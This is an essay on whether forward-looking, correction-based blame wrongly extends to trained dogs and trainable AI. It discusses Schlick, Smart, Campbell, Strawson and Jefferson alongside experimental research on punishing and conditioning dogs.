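# Trained animals, trainable AI and the limits of blame as correction

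## Blame meant to improve conduct, and the dog that stole the chops

To blame someone is to hold a wrong against them, by resenting it, reproaching them for it or sometimes demanding a penalty. Philosophers disagree about what justifies blame. Some think a wrongdoer who acted freely and badly deserves reproach, whatever good or harm it goes on to do. Others think reproach and punishment are justified because they make people behave better, regardless of what anyone deserves for the past. Blame justified in this second way is called forward-looking blame.

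Dogs are a problem for the forward-looking view, on which blame is appropriate because it can improve conduct. Reward and punishment also improve a dog's conduct, yet few people think dogs are blameworthy. On this view, it is not obvious why blame should stop at human beings, or where, if anywhere, it should stop. The same problem now arises for trainable AI systems, such as language models, whose behaviour comes largely from learning on data and feedback.

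The view that blame must be deserved more easily explains why dogs are not blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian version, in which praise and blame are justified because a person freely chooses her actions, and both recognise her dignity as a rational agent. A dog is not a rational agent in that sense, so blaming it is not justified. But this view requires people to have free will, and many philosophers doubt that they do if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events necessitate everything that happens. Much of the appeal of forward-looking blame is that it avoids this worry, since punishment can change what people do whether or not determinism is true.

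### Schlick's lesson and Smart's two schoolboys

Moritz Schlick was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers hostile to traditional metaphysics. He set out his forward-looking view in "When is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of *Problems of Ethics* (1930, in English 1939). He thought the old problem of free will came from confusing two meanings of "law". A law of the state compels people who want to do something else, whereas a law of nature only describes what happens and compels nobody. So a person is not under compulsion just because his desires have causes, and responsibility requires only that nobody is stopping him from acting on them. The Glasgow philosopher C. A. Campbell summarised this argument before attacking it in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951). Campbell's example of someone who lacks this freedom is a man with a pistol at his breast.

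Schlick explained responsibility through punishment. According to Bonicalzi's *Free Will* (2024), Schlick found the idea that adding pain to pain could produce any good by itself almost barbaric. He saw punishment as "an educative measure" that forms motives in the wrongdoer not to repeat the act and in other people not to copy it.

For Schlick, then, asking who is responsible means asking whose conduct to correct. The responsible person is the one in whom the causes came together as a motive, or in the words that Bonicalzi quotes, "the one upon whom the motive must have acted". A thief's vices may go back to a great-grandfather, but Schlick would not hold him responsible, because nobody can work out how much he contributed and he is generally out of reach. When one man threatens another into doing wrong, blame goes to the man who made the threat, because his is the behaviour that society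 wants to change. Schlick explained the reluctance to punish people with mental deficiencies in the same way: threats and promises would have no effect on them. On this view, responsibility depends on causation, since threats and rewards could not shape choices that had no causes.

Schlick never reduced this view to a definition, but his critic Campbell did. In Campbell's wording, Schlick's view is that a man is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can change the motives that led to it in a way that improves his future behaviour. Because Campbell goes on to refute the definition, it matters that the wording is his, but he could point to Schlick's own remark that the question of responsibility is "a matter only of knowing who is to be punished or rewarded".

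Thirty years after Schlick, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave the idea its most familiar illustration in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). The passage appears in Jefferson's *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (2019), which defends a reformed version of the view. Two boys neglect their schoolwork. Tommy is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments make no difference to whether he neglects it again. The other boy is merely lazy, so they do affect him. Smart accepted that the lazy boy's environment might entirely determine whether he does his homework. But "one part of the environment is the threatening schoolmaster", so holding the lazy boy responsible serves a practical purpose that holding Tommy responsible does not. On Jefferson's reading, Smart counted an agent as responsible as long as praise and blame could influence them.

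Smart's contrast is partly right, since people do go easier on a boy who cannot do better than on one who is lazy. But the same contrast puts a reasonably trained dog with the lazy boy.

### Campbell's dog

Campbell saw the problem ten years before Smart's paper and based his argument on the case of a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. If the master punishes the dog, he may well improve its motives for the next time chops are within reach.

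1. If Schlick is right, anyone whose motives punishment can improve is morally responsible for what those motives led to.
2. Punishment can improve the motives of a dog that steals chops.
3. So if Schlick is right, the dog is morally responsible for the theft.
4. The dog is not morally responsible for the theft.
5. So Schlick is wrong.

The steps are valid, so a defender of forward-looking blame has to reject a premise. The general worry behind them is the overextension objection, which is that such blame would apply to anything whose behaviour can be changed by correction, including things that nobody holds responsible.

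The argument depends more on its first premise than it may seem to. If Schlick had meant only that nobody beyond the reach of punishment is responsible, the dog would not count against his view, because a creature could be within reach of punishment and still fail some other test. His word "only" makes that reading hard to sustain, and Smart's view, as Jefferson reports it, rules it out too. Schlick does ask in his chapter title when a *man* is responsible, so perhaps he was assuming that the candidates were human. But a restriction to human beings needs a reason, and the power to improve under punishment does not provide one.

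Campbell supports the fourth premise only by pointing out that people do not ordinarily consider the lower animals morally responsible, and that Schlick had claimed to be analysing what people ordinarily mean by the term. This is a fair argument against Schlick, but a weaker one against someone who proposes to change the ordinary notion. Jefferson observes that most theories of responsibility, perhaps all, revise common opinion somewhere; a reviser has to show that the change is an improvement. So a philosopher could deny the fourth premise if he had a reason to treat dogs as responsible other than that his theory implies it.

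Campbell gave other cases. People hold the dead responsible for present troubles, though no punishment can reach them. They make allowances for a criminal with a wretched upbringing, though there is no reason to think he responds to correction any less or more than others do. They would also try to deter a sincere but muddle-headed man who, at great personal sacrifice, endangers the public by doing what he believes is his duty, but they wouldn't think him wicked. This last case is the closest to the dog's, except that here an adult with full human faculties is fit for correction without being blameworthy.

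Bonicalzi thinks Campbell took Schlick too literally. She argues that Schlick cared about whether one could in theory identify the agent in whom the causes of the act converged, not whether anyone can reach that agent now. Campbell had considered a similar amendment and rejected it because he took the whole point of Schlick's theory to be the control of future conduct. Bonicalzi's reading is more generous to Schlick, and it greatly weakens the objection about blaming the dead. But it doesn't weaken the objection about the dog, because hunger, opportunity and the smell of meat all converge in the dog, which is also still there to be corrected.

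### The counterexample without Campbell's explanation of it

Campbell thought that nobody blames the dog because people suppose it "couldn't help it", since its action was one link in an unbroken chain of causes and effects. They believe that human beings are different. He concluded that ordinary moral thinking requires a contra-causal freedom, the power to have chosen otherwise even if every prior cause had been the same. In *Has the Self “Free Will”?* he also wrote that we try to blame a man only for what we can regard him as wholly the author of.

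This explanation is not part of the numbered argument. The five steps do not mention causation, and a convinced determinist can accept all of them. There are also good reasons to doubt the explanation. If physicists found an uncaused event in the dog's brain just before it went for the chops, so that with the same past it might have stayed in its basket, hardly anyone would start to blame the dog. Campbell could consistently reply that he took contra-causal freedom to be one condition of responsibility among several. But then some other condition may be what rules out the dog, in which case the dog is no evidence for contra-causal freedom. It is also not clear that ordinary people share his picture of human choice. Bonicalzi notes that numerous scholars have recently found that the everyday concept of free will fits this picture much less well than he assumed.

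Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, describes another condition, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who located free will in the capacity for effective second-order volitions, which are desires about which of one's desires should lead one to act. A man on a diet, for example, wants the chop but also wants not to act on that desire. Watson writes that non-human beings presumably lack this capacity altogether. The capacity might have ordinary causes in those who do have it, so they could pass Frankfurt's test, and a dog could fail it, even in a fully deterministic world. Watson doubted that Frankfurt had found the whole of free will, since a desire about a desire is just another desire and has no special authority. That doubt doesn't affect the point here, which is that someone can agree with Campbell about the dog without accepting his view of freedom.

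### Strawson's two attitudes

The philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) changed the terms of the dispute by starting from how people react to one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Resentment and gratitude are both reactions to the quality of a person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that an action expresses.

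Taking the participant attitude towards someone means treating him as a party to a relationship, who can be resented, thanked and held to account. The objective attitude instead treats him as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thought the objective attitude could include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the sort of love that two adults feel for each other. He wrote that we can fight with someone we see this way, but cannot quarrel with him.

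Strawson used this distinction to say what was missing from the forward-looking philosophers' defence of punishment and condemnation. They appealed to the usefulness of these practices in regulating behaviour. Strawson has an imagined opponent object that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practices as people understand them, and he shared the objection. Usefulness in regulating behaviour is as good a reason for managing a dog as for managing a man. Jefferson argues that we are not holding a dog responsible when we punish or reward it to change what it does, and that Smart's account makes it hard to distinguish holding responsible from conditioning, which changes behaviour by associating it with rewards, punishments or signals of them.

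Strawson's account also shows why it is odd to say that the dog "couldn't help it". He sorted pleas into two groups. Those in the first, such as "He was pushed" and "He didn't know", excuse a particular injury but still treat the person who caused it as a fully responsible agent. "He couldn't help it" belongs here when it means that he had no alternative. Pleas in the second group, such as "He's only a child", present the person himself as someone not to resent, at least for now. The plea people would make for the dog ("it's only a dog") is surely closer to this second kind, and it doesn't depend on any theory about causes. Strawson thought it would be grotesque to describe a child's growing up as a gradual escape from a zone in which its behaviour is determined into one in which it is not. Yet parents do gradually move from training their children to holding them to account, and for a long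 time they do some of each.

Two more terms mark the dog's position. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible, and so praiseworthy or blameworthy, for what it does; Jefferson's "responsible agent" is much the same thing. Most adults are both. On the common view a dog is a moral patient only: a master who starves his dog wrongs it, and the dog that takes his lunch does not wrong him. (The philosopher Mark Rowlands has argued for a further category, the moral subject, which sometimes acts for moral reasons whether or not it is responsible for doing so.)

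### Why a thermostat would not do as well

Schlick can answer a version of Campbell's argument that uses a thermostat without adding anything to his theory. If a thermostat keeps the room too hot and somebody turns a screw, its future conduct improves. But punishment works on motives, and a thermostat has none, so turning the screw is not punishment.

He cannot say this about the dog, which wanted the chops. It learns from being scolded, and next time its fear of another scolding may outweigh its desire for the meat. Schlick thought punishment works on a thief in the same way, by making the motive that holds him back his strongest one the next time. Nor can a defender say that correcting the dog is impersonal, like repair. The dog has lived with its master for years and has a relationship with him, in which it can be affectionate or wary. He can also wrong the dog, unlike the thermostat,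 by correcting it too harshly. So if the dog is not blameworthy, it must lack something more specific than motives, the ability to learn, or ties to the person who corrects it.

A defender of forward-looking blame has three replies. One is to add a condition that dogs fail. Jefferson and several others do a version of this when they say that blame aims to develop moral agency instead of good behaviour. The risk is that the new condition alone will determine who is responsible, for reasons unconnected with what blame achieves. The result would be what Jefferson calls a hybrid theory, in which the good effects of blame only help to decide what to do with people already found responsible.

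He can also reject the fourth premise and grant that dogs are responsible to some extent. This is less strange than it sounds if responsibility comes in degrees, as it seems to with children. He would then have to explain what makes a dog slightly responsible. The fact that it improves when punished could not be the whole explanation, because some dogs improve faster than some people.

Or he can accept that blame is only training. On this reply the dog and the lazy boy are in the same position, and people are mistaken when they feel that blaming the boy adds something more. Smart was at least drawn to this view: according to Jefferson, he wanted to give up every belief and emotion that he took to be tainted by a lingering belief in contra-causal freedom. The reply is consistent, and the example of the dog does not refute it. Strawson doubted that anybody could live by it. He thought that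 people can for a while see a normal adult as a thing to be trained, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strains of involvement, but that they cannot keep it up, and that a person who somehow did would be cut off from everyone else.

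## What training changes in a dog

Campbell's case against Schlick relies on the premise that punishing a dog for stealing chops can improve its motives. Punishment changes what dogs do, but not all of its effects look like better motives. A swat with a newspaper can also teach a dog nothing, frighten it off its food altogether, or teach it to wait until its master has left the kitchen.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, an animal learns that one event signals another, as when a dog salivates at a sound that usually comes before food. In operant conditioning, it learns what its own acts lead to, repeating those that bring rewards and dropping those that hurt. The psychologist Richard Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) defines a punishment as an unpleasant stimulus that an animal would reject if it could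 choose between that stimulus and nothing. By this definition, a swat, an electric shock, or a scolding the dog minds is a punishment whether or not the dog has done anything wrong.

Suppose the master catches the dog with a chop in its mouth and swats it. On the theory Solomon favoured, the sight and smell of chops, and the feel of reaching for them, become signals of pain and begin to frighten the dog, which is Pavlovian conditioning. The dog then does something that ends the fright, such as retreating to its basket, and the relief rewards the retreat, which is operant conditioning. Solomon thought the effect of punishment lasts longer when the animal learns both the fear and the retreat. A rat that gets a brief shock for pressing a lever lets go within a fifth of a second. It learns to fear the lever but doesn't learn anything to do instead, so it should soon press again once the shocks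 stop. Solomon suggested keeping the shock on until the rat had gone to huddle in a corner, so that it would have both a fear and a habit to lose. This was speculation, and he said it still needed testing.

### How the chops come to predict punishment

Robert Rescorla took his doctorate under Solomon with experiments on fear and avoidance in dogs, according to Feuerbacher and Wynne, in *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research*. In 1972 he and Allan Wagner published a simple rule for how a signal comes to predict what follows it:

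ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the chops predict a swat, and ΔV is the change in V after one more theft. α is how noticeable the chops are, and β is how fast this kind of punishment drives learning. Both lie between 0 and 1. λ is the highest value of V that the punishment can support. The term in brackets is the gap between what happens to the dog and what it expected, so the dog learns nothing new from a swat it fully expects.

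In this example, αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1. The dog has never been near a chop, so V starts at 0.

- The first punished theft adds 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30, so V is 0.30.
- The second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, so V is 0.51.
- The third adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.147, so V is 0.657.

The dog learns about half as much from the third swat as from the first. After ten punished thefts, V is about 0.97, and further swats add little to it. If the master then stops punishing, λ drops to 0 and the same rule lowers V. A single unpunished theft after the third swat would reduce V from 0.657 to 0.46, more than undoing the third swat's effect.

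The rule also covers several signals at once, in which case the V in the brackets is the sum of their predictions. This matters for a master who can only punish the thefts he sees. When he is in the kitchen, chops lead to a swat, and when he is out they lead to a meal. Each theft in his absence weakens the chops as a signal of a swat, while his presence keeps getting stronger as one. If this continues long enough, the rule predicts that V for the chops will fall towards 0 and V for the master will rise towards 1, meaning that the dog will have learned to be careful of him.

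The model treats each theft as a single event, which leaves out the seconds between the bite and the swat. It doesn't predict what a dog will do when V is 0.657, which surely depends on how hungry the dog is. It treats the loss of fear as unlearning, although a fear that seems to have gone can return later or in another place. It also tracks signals but not whether the dog's own act brought on the punishment. This omission is serious because Church (1963), in a review of the experiments on punishment, concluded that an unpleasant stimulus suppresses an act more when it depends on that act than when it occurs regardless.

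### Timing, strength and something else to eat

Feuerbacher and Wynne describe how dogs can become passive when punishment doesn't depend on what they do. Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman, working in Solomon's laboratory, gave dogs shocks they could not avoid. When the dogs later had a chance to escape, many didn't try. Some escaped once but seemed to learn nothing from it, and sat passively through shocks they could have ended. Seligman and Steven Maier then identified the lack of control over the earlier shocks as a critical cause. Overmier and Seligman called the result learned helplessness. A dog whose owner beats it at unpredictable times is at some risk of the same thing, even if the owner believes he has good reasons.

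Delay weakens the connection between act and punishment even when the punisher has the right culprit. Solomon reports that, in several kinds of apparatus, punishment suppressed an act less the longer it was delayed. How much less depends on the strength of the punishment. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, shocked rats either immediately or 7, 14 or 28 seconds after an act he had trained them to perform for a reward. In some rats the effect of the shock grew steadily with its strength, whereas in others it set in abruptly. Rats shocked 24 seconds after pressing a bar are slower to stop pressing it than rats shocked immediately, but a signal between the press and the shock almost eliminates the difference. A sharp "No!" at the moment of the theft may likewise reduce the effect of delay in a dog.

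Timing matters at least as much for rewards. In three studies by Sarah Lord (2011), dogs had to touch a wand with their noses to earn dry food. A two-second delay slowed their learning and kept some from learning at all. Owners at dog training clubs take about a second on average to deliver the food, so even one more second could slow their dogs' learning.

The best-known experiment on delayed punishment in dogs is close to Campbell's example. Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968), in *Some Effects of Delay of Punishment on Resistance to Temptation in Dogs*, offered puppies a choice between meat and a less appealing dry food. An experimenter swatted the puppies with a rolled-up newspaper for going to the meat, one group immediately, one after 5 seconds and one after 15. During training, all three groups learned to leave the meat alone and were hard to tell apart. The delay made a clear difference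 only when the experimenters left the hungry puppies alone with the meat. Puppies that had been swatted immediately held out for about two weeks, those in the 5-second group for about eight days, and those in the 15-second group for about three minutes.

These puppies had another food they could safely eat, and Solomon thought that such alternatives make punishment far more effective. He cites an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who rewarded animals for taking one route to food, later punished them for taking it, and then opened a new rewarded route. The animals never used the old one again. Housebreaking works the same way, because the dog may urinate outdoors. Where an experiment offered no alternative, the animal had to risk punishment or go hungry, and Solomon suspected that this explained many reports that punishment works only for a while. In his own early observations, puppies that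 he had swatted for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve to death if horsemeat was all they had.

The effect of punishment also depends on its strength. Experimenters have given rats, cats or dogs shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only rouse the animal, and may even serve as a cue that food is coming. Stronger ones suppress the punished act temporarily, still stronger ones suppress it partly but permanently, and the strongest suppress it completely. Animals also get used to punishment, so one that builds up slowly tends to work less well than one that starts at full strength. A kind master who begins with a murmur and works up to a shout may therefore end up harsher than necessary. Starting too harshly is a worse mistake. Solomon notes that a moderate shock delivered while a dog is eating can permanently stop it from eating in that setting.

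B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the period, held that punishment suppresses behaviour only briefly and that reward controls it better. Solomon admired the kindness of this view but called its scientific basis shabby. Trials with pet dogs still give mixed results. In *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods in Stopping Chasing Behavior in Dogs*, Johnson and Wynne (2024) randomly assigned nineteen dogs to training with shock collars or with food to stop them from chasing a fast-moving lure. Every dog in the collar group stopped and none in the food groups did, though the collared dogs yelped when shocked. The sample was small, the training was short, and the task was to suppress something that dogs love doing. When China, Mills and Cooper (2020) compared methods on 63 dogs that mostly needed to learn to come when called, the dogs whose trainers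 concentrated on rewards obeyed sooner and needed fewer repeated commands. Stealing chops is more like chasing the lure, since the act itself rewards the dog. None of this settles whether anyone should use shock collars, because a method that stops the chasing may still wrong the dog.

### The guilty look

Many owners would say that their dog has learned more than fear. They come home, the dog hangs its head and won't meet their eyes, and they find the empty plate only afterward. If the look expresses guilt, the dog must be judging what it did by a rule it has accepted as its own.

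Alexandra Horowitz tested this idea with fourteen dogs in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009). Each owner forbade the dog to take a treat and left the room. The experimenter then either let the dog have the treat or took it away. When the owner returned, they either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. Horowitz sometimes misinformed owners about whether the dog had eaten the treat, so some scolded dogs that had eaten nothing. Scolded dogs looked guiltier than dogs greeted warmly, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Among the scolded dogs, those that hadn't eaten it looked guiltier than those that had. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) suggest that the innocent dogs may not have expected a scolding and so were more frightened by it.

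This leaves standing the owners' main claim that the look comes before any scolding. To test it, the ethologist Julie Hecht and two colleagues asked owners in Budapest to come back into a room, watch how their dogs greeted them, and say whether the dogs had eaten some forbidden food. Of 54 owners, 40 judged correctly, according to Dog Law Reporter's *Do Dogs Display Guilt after Eating Forbidden Hot Dogs?* (2012). But the owners had seen in an earlier round whether their dogs obeyed, and could often have judged correctly from that alone. When the researchers counted only the owners who were most likely to be relying on the greeting, the success disappeared. Hecht concluded that owners could not tell from behaviour alone whether their dogs had eaten the food. Excluding owners after the fact is not ideal, and the researchers did not control which dogs ate the food, because the dogs chose for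 themselves.

Ostojić and colleagues fixed both problems with 96 dogs in Croatia. After each owner had forbidden the food and left, the experimenter either removed it or let the dog eat it, at random. For half of each group, she then put food back where both the owner and the dob could see it. The owner returned, watched the dog in silence for ten seconds and said whether it had eaten the food. Owners accused 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the food and 26 of the 48 that had not. Putting the food back made no overall difference either.

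So the look seems to be a response to an angry owner, not to the dog's misdeed or the evidence of it. With only 48 dogs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers also worry that the experimenter interfered with the dogs' memory of the ban. When a dog was slow to eat, she tapped the floor near the food, which the dog may have taken as permission. Even without these problems, the results would be weak evidence about whether the dog had learned a rule, since many people break a rule they know and then greet the next person cheerfully.

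### Unequal rewards and withheld food

Other experiments suggest that dogs respond to more than their own gains and losses. In *The Absence of Reward Induces Inequity Aversion in Dogs*, Range, Horn, Virányi and Huber (2009) repeatedly asked dogs to give a paw. Dogs that got no food while a partner beside them was rewarded for the same trick gave up sooner, and seemed more stressed, than dogs that worked alone without a reward. An animal with a sense of fairness would presumably also mind getting bread while its partner got sausage, but the dogs didn't.

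Frustration is another possible explanation, since food that keeps appearing and going elsewhere may be harder to bear than no food at all. Horowitz's *Fair Is Fine, but More Is Better* (2012) also counts against the fairness reading. Dogs watched one trainer reward them and another dog equally while a second trainer rewarded the two unequally, then chose which trainer to approach. They had no clear preference for the fair trainer over one who had given them less than the other dog, and they preferred a trainer who had given them more. The finding about unrewarded dogs may well be sound, but it doesn't show that they object to unfairness itself.

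There is better evidence that dogs respond to human intentions. In *Dogs Distinguish Human Intentional and Unintentional Action*, Schünemann and colleagues (2021) had an experimenter pass food to 51 dogs through a gap in a transparent screen and then stop. Sometimes she pulled the food back on purpose, sometimes she fumbled and dropped it on her side, and sometimes the gap was blocked. The dogs could walk round the screen to get the food, and they waited longer before doing so when she had withheld it deliberately. In *Unwilling or Unable?*, Völter and colleagues (2023) ran two further experiments with a total of 96 dogs and tracked their movements by computer. These dogs also reacted differently depending on whether a person was unwilling or unable to feed them.

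This resembles Strawson's distinction between accidental and contemptuous injuries. A dog could draw it in a much simpler way, though. Most pet dogs have seen thousands of hands withdraw food, and they may have learned that this movement means "no" while a fumble usually ends in a snack. In that case they would be reading a signal, as they read the master's voice, without any idea of what the person intends. The dogs in the study by Völter and colleagues also showed no preference afterwards between the two experimenters. That is a little surprising if they had taken one of them to be unkind, and it gives no sign that they held the teasing against her. (Whether dogs ever hold one another to anything, in play for instance, is a separate question.)

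### Three lessons the dog may have learned

A dog that has stopped stealing chops may have learned that eating them is dangerous when its master is near, that eating them is dangerous whoever is there, or that eating them is forbidden. In all three cases, it will leave the chops alone when its master is near. Its behavior in other situations should show which of these it learned.

| What the dog has learned about eating the chops | The master goes out | The dog finds that theft is now safe | Another dog takes the chops |
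|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous when the master is near | It eats | It eats | No objection |
| Dangerous | It holds back | It eats | No objection |
| Forbidden | It should hold back | It may still hold back | It may object |

The entries for "forbidden" are hedged because a dog that eats the chops as soon as the door closes might know they are forbidden but give in to temptation, as people on diets do. Eating them in the master's absence is therefore good evidence that the dog does not think the chops are always dangerous, but weaker evidence that it does not understand a rule.

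Dogs often behave as if the person were the danger. Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Generalize or Personalize*, describe earlier experiments in which dogs left forbidden food alone while the person who had forbidden it was watching. They took it more often when she was distracted or had turned her back, and took it when she left the room. To test whether dogs linked the ban to the person or to the situation, Hertel and colleagues put two dishes of food in front of 39 pet dogs, one 120 centimetres away and the other 350. With no ban in force, the dogs took the nearer dish in 3.13 of 4 trials on average. An experimenter then stood over the nearer dish, said "This is mine!" in a firm voice, and blocked any dog that came for it. She repeated the ban before each test, and what she did next varied.

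| What happened after the ban | Trials out of 4 in which dogs took the forbidden dish |
|---|---|
| She stayed | 1.28 |
| She left for five seconds and came back | 1.87 |
| She left and another woman took her place | 2.28 |

The results fall between two explanations of what the dogs learned. The woman's return did not restore the ban completely, though it should have if the dogs had learned only that the dish was dangerous near her. Replacing her with a second woman made a difference, which it should not have if they had learned that the dish was dangerous whoever was there. Some of what they learned did carry over to the second woman, since they took the dish less often with her than with no ban at all. Dogs that had the leave-and-return test late in the session also obeyed more than those that had it first, which suggests that with repetition they came to connect the ban with the person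 who gave it.

Hertel and colleagues conclude that dogs attach a prohibition to the immediate situation and can't learn a general rule just from being told it. That may be too strong. They report that the dogs chose neither dish in roughly 40 per cent of trials, and it is hard to say whether those dogs were obeying or merely intimidated. A woman who returned and stood silently behind the near dish may have drawn attention to it. "This is mine!" could also be read as a claim that lapses when the claimant walks off, and the only consequences the dogs had faced for ignoring it were a sharp word and a blocked path.

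Longer training can produce habits that carry over better. In *Using Principles from Applied Behaviour Analysis to Address an Undesired Behaviour*, four dogs whose owners had trained them not to jump up at people also stayed down for a person who had not trained them, over two weeks of tests. However, she knew the owners' procedure, and nobody tested the dogs with a second stranger who didn't. But Feuerbacher and Wynne describe five pathologically nervous pointers whose trainers got them to hunt and to bring birds back to a person. The dogs looked normal in the field but had not improved on the standard tests of nervousness.

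The best evidence that a dog can learn more than to be wary of its master comes from the puppies that Solomon, Turner and Lessac punished immediately. They had been swatted only when the experimenter was present, yet they avoided the meat for about two weeks when nobody was there. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can account for this, because they had never eaten the meat unpunished in his absence, so the meat still partly predicted a swat. Their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they understood the meat to be forbidden, and so can that of Solomon's starving puppies. People have starved rather than eat what their religion forbids, but an animal that is only terrified of a food will also starve rather than eat it.

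Psychologists usually look for signs that a child has grasped a rule in how the child treats other people. Three-year-olds protest when someone else breaks the rule of a game, but only where the rule applies, so they must be doing more than protecting themselves. The column about another dog taking the chops is therefore the most informative part of the table, but Hertel and colleagues accept that they could not run this test on dogs, so their experiment leaves it blank. Most researchers follow the early animal psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's principle that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains what it does. Morgan watched his own dog, Tony, learn by trial and error to lift the latch of a garden gate, eventually so neatly that visitors might have thought the dog understood the mechanism. The principle favours the explanation that a dog that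 stops stealing chops has learned that taking them is dangerous, not that it is forbidden. But it is only a rule of caution, and it can't show that no dog has ever learned that something is forbidden.

Campbell's premise requires only what Schlick asked for, which is that the restraining motive win next time. It did win in the puppies that were punished immediately, when they were alone in a room with meat in front of them.

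## Forward-looking accounts that admit children and exclude dogs

Defenders of forward-looking blame can hardly deny that punishment improves dogs, since swats with a newspaper kept hungry puppies away from meat for two weeks, but they can say that this is the wrong kind of improvement. Several philosophers have rebuilt the theory on that reply. Richard Arneson showed how to revise Smart's version in *The Smart theory of moral responsibility and desert* (2003), and Manuel Vargas, Victoria McGeer and Anneli Jefferson have since developed other versions. All four think that blame should make people more sensitive to moral reasons, so that they recognise them better and are more willing to act on them. In this sense, a girl improves if she stops kicking her brother because it hurts him, but not if she stops only because she would lose pocket money.

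For Smart, as Jefferson reads him, each act of blame had to improve the person blamed. The newer accounts instead require that the practice of blaming make people more responsive to moral reasons over time. *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame* (Cabantangan, 2024) describes Vargas's version as having two tiers. At the lower tier, if a friend takes money from your wallet, you may blame her because she took it on purpose and so showed ill will, without considering how your anger will affect her. At the upper tier, the nature of the effects justifies the practice of blaming people on such grounds. So a thief who shrugs off one reproach, perhaps because she doesn't respect the person making it, can still be blameworthy.

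This shift to whole practices brings the theory closer to ordinary blame, but it doesn't exclude dogs, since scolding dogs also does some good on the whole, even if some dogs ignore some scoldings. The new aim has to exclude them by itself. Adopting it only for that purpose would look suspicious, but there are better reasons to adopt it. Fear of a punisher tends to fade when he leaves the room, whereas someone who understands why theft is wrong can apply that understanding to cases for which nobody has ever punished her. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, adds that people keep renegotiating the norms for how to treat one another and need continual feedback to keep up with them. Training in a fixed list of dos and don'ts would soon be out of date.

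McGeer thinks of this feedback as an exchange. The blamer asks the wrongdoer for an answer, which may be an excuse, a justification or an admission. If he is sorry and means to do better, the blamer may forgive him, which makes him more confident that he can. If he is indignant, the two argue about what the moral reasons are, and the blamer may be the one with something to learn. McGeer also treats "You could have done otherwise" as part of this exchange. She takes it mainly as encouragement, whereas Campbell took it to require a break in the chain of causes. On her view, the blamer is telling the wrongdoer that he is capable of doing better, and saying so helps to make it true.

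Nobody can have such an argument with a dog, but an agent can meet McGeer's official requirement without being able to argue. She writes that it need only be susceptible to the influence of attitudes such as resentment, "experienced as a form of moral address". A dog is susceptible to its master's anger, so it fails her test only if it experiences the anger as something else, such as a threat.

### Jefferson's reply about dogs, and her break with Vargas

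Jefferson argues that people who correct a dog want only to change what it does and do not expect it to understand why its act was wrong. Blame in her sense aims at moral understanding, so it applies only to those who can, at least in principle, grasp moral reasons and act on them, and she says dogs cannot. She therefore rejects the first premise of Campbell's argument. She can grant him that the swat works and that the dog is not responsible, because on her account improving under punishment is not enough for responsibility.

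Vargas would also exclude the dog, but for a different reason. His account of why blaming is a good practice appeals to the effects of blame. His separate account of which agents are responsible lists capacities, chiefly the capacity to detect moral considerations and govern oneself by them. Anyone can check whether a dog has these capacities without knowing what blame is for.

Jefferson thinks that this gives up too much of Smart's idea. She defines a responsible agent as one whose moral agency can be developed or sustained by holding it responsible. By moral agency she means roughly the sensitivity to moral reasons that blame is supposed to foster. The same fact then explains why someone is responsible and why it makes sense to blame him. Her definition also partly answers the worry that any condition added to exclude dogs would be unrelated to what blame achieves. Her condition follows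 from the aim of blame, since there is no point in trying to teach moral reasons to a creature that cannot learn them.

Jefferson and Vargas disagree about people whom nobody can influence. Jefferson's account exempts anyone who in general cannot learn from being held responsible, a conclusion Vargas resists. Jefferson is also willing to say, against Campbell, that the dead are strictly speaking no longer blameworthy, although they were while they lived and people may still condemn what they did.

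McGeer objects that the two halves of Vargas's theory can conflict. If the practice of blaming works well enough, its effects could justify blaming someone who lacks the capacities for responsibility. Jefferson admits that her own account has a version of this problem, because she also counts the effects of blame on bystanders. Suppose the master denounces the dog as a thief in front of his children, and they grow more honest as a result. Her theory implies that the dog is not responsible, but it also seems to imply that the master should denounce it.

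Jefferson has two answers to cases of this kind. The first is that nobody becomes a better moral agent by blaming those who are not responsible, because such blame rests on a mistake about what to expect of them. This is doubtful as a general rule, since children can learn a good lesson from misplaced blame, and Jefferson herself calls the question empirical. The second is that benefits to other people cannot outweigh an individual's right not to be blamed when it is not blameworthy. This answer is more secure, but it relies on a principle of fairness that she adds to the account of what blame achieves. She sees nothing wrong with adding it, because someone can judge blame by its consequences without judging everything that way.

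### Four cases

Jefferson's paper discusses all of the cases in the table below. The entries for the dog record what she assumes about dogs.

| | Does correction change its behaviour? | Can blame teach it why the act was wrong? | Could blame do so later? | Jefferson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year-old who hits | Yes | No | Yes | Not responsible |
| An older child who kicks | Yes | Partly | Yes, more fully | Partly responsible |
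| An adult dog that steals | Yes | No | No | Not responsible |
| A human who will never understand moral reasons | Often | No | No | Not responsible |

When a one-year-old hits a playmate or a parent, Jefferson takes the child's hand away and says "no", without blaming the child. She thinks adults rely on conditioning with children too young to have a concept of wrongness. At this age, then, adults treat a child much as they treat a dog.

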